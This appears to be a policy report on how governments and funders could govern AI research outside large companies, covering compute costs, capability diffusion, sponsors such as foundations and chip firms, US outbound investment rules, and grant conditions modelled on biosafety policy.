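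A ban on ideas is much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, which can be counted. Much of the useful research runs on a few machines, and some of it needs only pencil and paper. Governments have restricted dangerous knowledge before. American law has controlled information about nuclear weapons since 1946, including some work by people who never had access to government secrets. But in 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, and dropped the case after other publications printed similar information. Knowledge of how to train language models is already far more widespread than that information was.

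A narrower ban would be easier to enforce and less harmful to science. It could apply to a few lines of research that mainly help large training runs and exempt work on medicine or on understanding existing models. But researchers often can't tell in advance which category an idea belongs to. FlashAttention, for example, helped both small academic projects and the largest companies.

Verification is another obstacle. Ansari compared 20 ways of checking or controlling how people use AI hardware and found that those most needed for a treaty, such as meters built into chips, were the least developed. He cites one estimate that the technology would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. Governments could send inspectors to large data centres much sooner, but they would have less assurance about activity elsewhere.

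MIRI acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet, but its proposal is the only one in the table that addresses the possibility that outsiders continue their work during a long halt. People who think the danger is smaller or decades away will object that the proposal harms research too much. The disagreement is mostly about how dangerous the next few generations of AI will be, which facts about universities' computing budgets can't settle.

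### Using the time before capabilities spread

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) proposes that governments prepare for capabilities they can't contain. As hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve, more people can afford to train a model of any given quality. The same improvements let the biggest spenders train more capable models, so they usually discover new capabilities first. This gives society some time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability.

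How long a given capability takes to become cheap depends on the rate of progress. At $3 per chip-hour, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP costs about $2.1 billion. If training methods become three times as efficient each year and hardware performance per dollar rises 1.3-fold, the same capability would cost $10 million after 3.9 years. If methods improved at a fifth of that rate, or about 1.25-fold a year, it would take 11 years. If followers improved their methods 16-fold a year, which may be possible when they can learn from the leaders' models, it would take less than two.

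Open-weight releases shorten outsiders' wait for frontier capability much more. The best downloadable models trail the frontier by only months, and an outsider can use one without paying for any training. The time available to prepare therefore depends mainly on when companies publish their weights. Rules on large developers can affect that decision, but rules on university clusters would have very little effect on it.

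Pilz, Heim and Brown want the leading developers to test their models for new dangers and share what they find, so that governments can build defences. Anthropic did something like this when it gave selected partners Claude Mythos Preview before a wider release, which let them look for weaknesses in their own software. Defences may not keep up, though, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed.

Some dangers may also have no adequate defence, however much is spent. A new disease, for example, could spread faster than doctors can make a vaccine, even with the earliest possible warning. For such cases, Pilz, Heim and Brown suggest that governments also intervene in the spread of particularly dangerous capabilities. For most other dangers, preparation has the advantage of working whoever the next developer is, even if no compute threshold covers them.

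### What research could lose

Open-science advocates object that rules designed for companies could protect those companies from competition. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* (2023) argues that public access to models lets more people find their faults, and that tight control by a few companies would itself be dangerous. Several prominent signatories worked for companies that release open weights, including Meta and Mistral, so they also had a commercial interest in openness. But researchers at Ai2 and in the Swiss programme, who have no product to defend, make the same case.

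Concentrated ownership gives the objection some force. Sastry and colleagues list centralised power among the risks of their own proposals. If a government decides who may use large clusters, it can favour companies it trusts or punish critics. Kryś and colleagues argue that collectively owned models could help people avoid depending on a few companies. They also say that training methods that leave data with its owners could use information those owners won't share.

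The current laws do little of this damage, because no university or nonprofit model has reached their main thresholds. That could change first in Europe, where a successor to Apertus 1.5 trained with 50% more compute would pass 10²⁵ FLOP and lose the open-source exception. Its developers would then have to assess systemic risks and track serious incidents, much like a company with thousands of employees. They could ask the Commission to accept evidence that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones, and they would have a good case if it were a year and a half behind the frontier.

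Some duties would be easy to extend to smaller developers. The short report that California requires for each new model contains little that isn't already in a good model card, the standard description published with a model. If every developer of a capable model had to publish such a report, Open Athena's small team would need only a few hours to write it. Independent audits and continuous risk monitoring would cost far more, and a grant that pays for computing time may not cover them.

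Whether the expensive duties are worth extending depends on what a new model adds. Kryś and colleagues recommend looking at marginal risk, the harm a model makes possible beyond what existing technology already allows. Most university models add very little marginal risk today, because someone who wanted to misuse a general model could download Kimi K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3, which are much more capable than Apertus or Olmo.

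But that comparison depends on companies continuing to publish stronger models. If they stopped, a university or public model might eventually become the best one anyone could download, and its release would then deserve the scrutiny that governments now reserve for companies. A rule based on capability at the time of release could adjust automatically, provided someone independent had the access, staff and computing power to test the model before its weights became public.

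## Can those who pay for AI steer development outside companies?

Nearly every large model built outside companies has needed a sponsor, because its developers had little or nothing to sell. A sponsor can turn down a project before it rents any chips, and can set conditions that the law doesn't require. Sponsors have the most power over the most expensive work, because few donors can afford to fund it. At $3 per chip-hour, a training run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $21 million, and one at the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $210 million.

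### Who pays

| Who pays | Example | Amount | What the payer can influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research councils | US National Science Foundation's share of a five-year project led by Ai2 | $75 million | Which proposals win, and on what terms |
| Other public bodies | Swiss programme behind Apertus | CHF 20 million through 2028 | The model's aims, and time on public supercomputers |
| Philanthropies | Coefficient Giving's October 2026 grant to Epoch AI | $22.7 million | Subjects and staff numbers |
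| Chip companies | Nvidia's share of the Ai2 project | $77 million | Hardware and software |
| Wealthy founders | Computing time from the Huang foundation | $108.3 million by May 2026 | Who gets time, and from which supplier |
| Buyers of tokens | Rewards for training Covenant-72B | Computing worth about $1 million | The token's price |

The largest gift in the table comes from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's foundation, which also supplied the computing for Marin 535B. The foundation buys computing time from the cloud company CoreWeave and donates it to universities and other nonprofits, Cherney reported for Reuters in May 2026. At $3 per chip-hour, the $108.3 million would buy about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP if spent on a single run, seven times what Apertus 1.5 used and a tenth of Grok 4's total. The gift also brings business to CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia plans to offer some recipients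 free help from its engineers. Researchers may choose their own subjects but still end up writing software for Nvidia's chips.

Some groups that study AI companies also depend on very few donors. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists the $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025) alongside $8.5 million from the same foundation in April 2025. Much of the public evidence on AI computing power comes from Epoch AI, so one foundation's priorities affect what everyone else can learn about it.

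### EleutherAI and LAION

EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord who wanted an open alternative to GPT-3. They turned down early offers of money and trained their first models on chips that Google lent to researchers. In 2021 they accepted computing from CoreWeave, then a small company. CoreWeave had Nvidia chips instead of Google's TPUs, so the group wrote new training software, GPT-NeoX, and used it to train a model with 20 billion parameters. That run took about 5.7 × 10²² FLOP, which would cost roughly $120,000 on H100s at $3 an hour. CoreWeave got a well-known model that showed what its service could do in return for a modest gift.

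EleutherAI became a nonprofit institute in 2023. The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* names six funders: Stability AI, Hugging Face, CoreWeave, the cloud company Lambda, the investor Nat Friedman and the design company Canva. The first four sold AI models or services for building and running them. EleutherAI was independent of OpenAI and Google, but much of its support came from smaller companies in the same industry.

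The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) reports that by early 2025 EleutherAI's funders also included Open Philanthropy and the Omidyar Network, and that its annual budget was under $3 million. Its director, Stella Biderman, had refused a venture capitalist's offer to raise $100 million if the institute gave up its charitable status. The entire $3 million would have bought about as much computing as Ai2 used to pretrain Olmo 3 32B, leaving nothing for salaries. By then EleutherAI had stopped trying to build the largest open models. Biderman said that others with far bigger budgets were doing it, and the institute turned to maintaining datasets and training software and studying how models reach decisions. The funders may never have asked for that change, but the small budget made it hard to avoid.

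LAION, a German nonprofit, had a similar start. Its founder, the schoolteacher Christoph Schuhmann, recalled that the former hedge fund manager Emad Mostaque joined the volunteers' chat in 2021 and offered to pay for computing without conditions. The first cloud chips would have cost around $9,000 or $10,000. Mostaque's company, Stability AI, then used LAION's collection of links to captioned images to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, and hired some of LAION's researchers. A sponsor can gain a great deal without setting conditions if the volunteers already want to make something it needs. LAION later got time on public supercomputers, which made it less dependent on one company.

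### What OpenAI's donors could influence

OpenAI's years as a pure nonprofit are unusually well documented because Elon Musk later sued the company. OpenAI (2024) reports that its founders planned to raise $100 million in 2015, but Musk urged them to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others didn't provide. The Chronicle of Philanthropy puts donations over the first four years at about $137 million. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Musk testified to giving roughly $38 million in donations and rent, which would be 28% of the total. OpenAI says he gave "less than $45M", or up to a third.

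Open Philanthropy promised another $30 million in 2017, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The foundation wanted a say in how OpenAI handled the risks of AI, and thought that influence mattered more than the extra money. The two donors together account for about half of the $137 million.

Musk tried to use his position later that year. OpenAI had concluded that it would need billions of dollars a year and was planning a for-profit arm. By its account, Musk wanted majority ownership, initial control of the board and to be chief executive, and he withheld his donations during the talks. The LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman paid for salaries and operations in the meantime. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified that the organisation was running "on a shoestring" and raised just under $50 million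 in 2018 against a goal of $100 million.

So Musk could cause a crisis by withholding money, but he couldn't take control while somebody else was willing to pay. The donors as a group couldn't keep OpenAI a pure nonprofit either. OpenAI says it created its "capped-profit" company, which limited investors' returns, in March 2019, three months after Musk told it to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it".

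Influence through the board was also weaker than it seemed. The nonprofit's directors fired Altman in November 2023, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The directors still had the legal power to choose the chief executive, but by then the company could not run without its employees and Microsoft's computing.

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI tested whether a donor can enforce a nonprofit's original purpose years later. Bloomberg's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026) reports that he acknowledged having no contract that set the terms of his gifts. The defence argued that the donations were not specific enough to create a charitable trust, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The jury did not reach that question because it found that Musk had sued too late, as Goldman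 reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk would have been in a much stronger position if he had set written conditions and paid in stages.

State attorneys general, who supervise charities, had more success. Before OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured commitments that the nonprofit would keep control and that its safety committee could halt a release. State attorneys general could do the same with an institute such as Ai2, but not with a developer that has never been a charity.

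### American limits on investing in Chinese AI

Governments can also control private money directly. A Treasury Department rule in force since January 2025 restricts American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. It sorts AI investments partly by the training compute of the systems the Chinese developer makes:

- above 10²³ operations, the investor must notify the Treasury;
- above 10²⁵, or above 10²⁴ for a system trained mainly on biological sequences, the rule bans the investment.

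The rule also bans investment in developers of AI for military use or mass surveillance, regardless of how much compute is used. Based on compute alone, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 would trigger only a notification.

These tiers may soon disappear. On October 22, 2026, the Treasury proposed to ban investment in Chinese companies that develop any "super intelligence system", as WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) explains. The term includes ordinary AI agents, industrial robots and self-driving cars, according to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*. Rhodium Group thinks AI now changes too fast for one compute figure to identify the advanced models. The public can comment until December 7, and the law requires a final rule by March 13, 2027.

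Neither version applies much to universities or volunteers. The current rule lists share purchases, loans that carry an owner's rights, joint ventures, stakes in investment funds and new operations in China, but not gifts or research grants. An American foundation could therefore pay a Chinese university to train a large model without breaking this rule, although it could not buy shares in a company that trained the same model. If an American university opened a laboratory in China to train such a model, the rule might cover it as a new operation.

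It is hard to tell how well investors comply. For its cost estimate, the Treasury assumed 318 affected deals a year, or about 560 over 21 months. The Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports about 100 notifications in that time. Some investors may have ignored the rule, and officials have been monitoring deals that might be prohibited or that nobody reported. But the Treasury deliberately set its estimate high, prohibited deals don't produce notifications, and some investors probably stayed out of China.

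### Conditions on grants and public computing

The best precedent for safety conditions on research money comes from biology. Under a US policy issued in 2014, universities had to review research on 15 dangerous germs and toxins if it might, for example, make a disease spread more easily. The policy applied to any American institution that received federal money for life sciences, even when someone else paid for the experiment. An institution that broke the rules could lose its federal funding.

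The same design would work fairly well for AI. A university that receives federal research money would have to test any large model it trained, including one trained on donated chips. The rule might not cover a project like Marin if its nonprofit took no federal money.

Funders can quickly stop research they pay for. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous. This halted 21 projects, and officials later exempted ten of them. The government could only ask privately funded researchers to stop.

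Compliance was a bigger problem once the pause ended in 2017. The health department set up a special review for the riskiest proposals, but only a handful had gone through it by 2023, and the Government Accountability Office found that the criteria for referring a project were unclear. Agencies were also slow to check on work they had funded. The nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance, which paid for coronavirus research in Wuhan, filed one required progress report nearly two years late, and the department's inspector general found that the National Institutes of Health had not followed up promptly. The department did not impose a five-year federal funding ban on EcoHealth until January 2025, and AI developers would release several generations of models during a delay that long.

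In May 2025 President Trump ordered tougher terms, under which an institution could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years if one of its researchers violated them. He also asked for a plan to oversee research done without federal funding, which the earlier policies had largely left out.

Public computing centres are better placed than grant agencies to enforce conditions. They provide computing time in limited allocations, can see how much of it a project is using, and can suspend an account the same day. However, most of their current terms concern scientific merit and openness. France's national computing agency gives free computing time for open research on condition that users publish the results, and Google also expects researchers in its free programme to share their work. These terms suit most science, but they encourage researchers to release a model even if it turns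 out to be dangerous. A centre that wanted to prevent such a release would have to put an exception in the agreement before training began.

### Work that needs no sponsor

All these forms of influence weaken as research gets cheaper. About half of the innovations Barnett traced needed no more than eight H100s, which cost about $17,000 a month at $3 per chip-hour. Many software engineers could pay for a few weeks of that themselves. Leading contestants in the nanoGPT speedrun spent far less, and the competition still produced Muon. No grant agency could have stopped that work by refusing to fund it. A university could still discipline its employees, but not someone working independently with their own money.

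Token networks need more money than that, but it comes from thousands of buyers who may know little about the project. Buyers who dislike what the network is training can do little except sell the token. The people who control the payments have much more power. Covenant AI accused Bittensor's co-founder of cutting off its token income. If the accusation is true, one person could stop payments on a network that is supposed to have no leader. A government could put pressure on such a person, or on the exchanges where people buy the tokens.

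A government would have more trouble with a network that nobody controlled. In 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a program that hides the origin of cryptocurrency payments. An appeals court ruled in 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its authority, because nobody owned or could change the core code. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in 2025.

Foreign governments can ignore funders in other countries. No American foundation or research council had a say in Abu Dhabi's Falcon models or the Shanghai AI Laboratory's Intern-S1. Suppliers of computing had more influence, at least over Falcon 180B, because Abu Dhabi rented Amazon's chips to train that model.

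Funders therefore have the most control over large models and the least over new methods. They could probably keep a university from training a model at the EU threshold, since it would need to find $21 million elsewhere. They could do very little about a cheap method that lets the next developer reach the same capability for $2 million.

### The objection from academic freedom

Researchers have good reason to fear conditions on funding, because a funder that gains the power to stop dangerous work can use it for other purposes. In April 2025 the US government froze more than $2 billion in grants to Harvard after the university rejected demands about its hiring, admissions and governance. The frozen money included grants for medical research unrelated to the dispute. A federal judge ruled the freeze unlawful that September.

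American law limits the conditions the government can attach to its funding. The Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that the government could not require groups fighting AIDS abroad to adopt its view of prostitution as a condition of funding. The government can decide what its programmes pay for, but it can't use the money to control what recipients say outside them. Under that ruling, requiring tests of a federally funded model looks fairly safe, but making recipients agree not to publish their privately funded research would be much harder to defend.

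Funders' restrictions are a particular worry for safety researchers, who sometimes need to build what a cautious funder would forbid, such as a model deliberately trained to deceive so that they can study deception. They also need to be able to criticise the companies that pay for some of their work. Epoch AI had this problem with FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics questions that OpenAI paid for. OpenAI had access to most of the questions, and its contract kept Epoch AI from disclosing the funding until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model's score on them in December 2024. Epoch AI later said it should have insisted on more openness.

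A common answer is that funders already choose what gets built. Ai2's main funder moved from general models towards practical uses of AI, though no safety rule required it to. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the Omidyar Network bought a stake in Anthropic with the stated aim of preserving the company's ethical commitments. The Omidyar Network's chief executive, Mike Kubzansky, wants donors to pay for the "seat belts and catalytic converters" of AI, such as tools for auditing models. Lucy Bernholz, who studies digital civil society at Stanford, thinks most foundations are wrong to press charities to adopt AI and should fund safety tests instead.

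This reply is right that no funding is neutral, but it only partly answers the objection. If one foundation declines a proposal, the researchers can ask another. They have almost no alternative when their university must accept a condition on everything it does or lose all its federal grants. The number of independent sponsors therefore matters a great deal. The *Sponsors* page of vLLM, a community project that makes software for running models, lists 20 organisations that provide computing, including the rival chip makers AMD, Intel and Nvidia, and five that give cash. With so many sponsors, no single one could easily dictate what the project builds, which also means that none could make it follow a safety rule.
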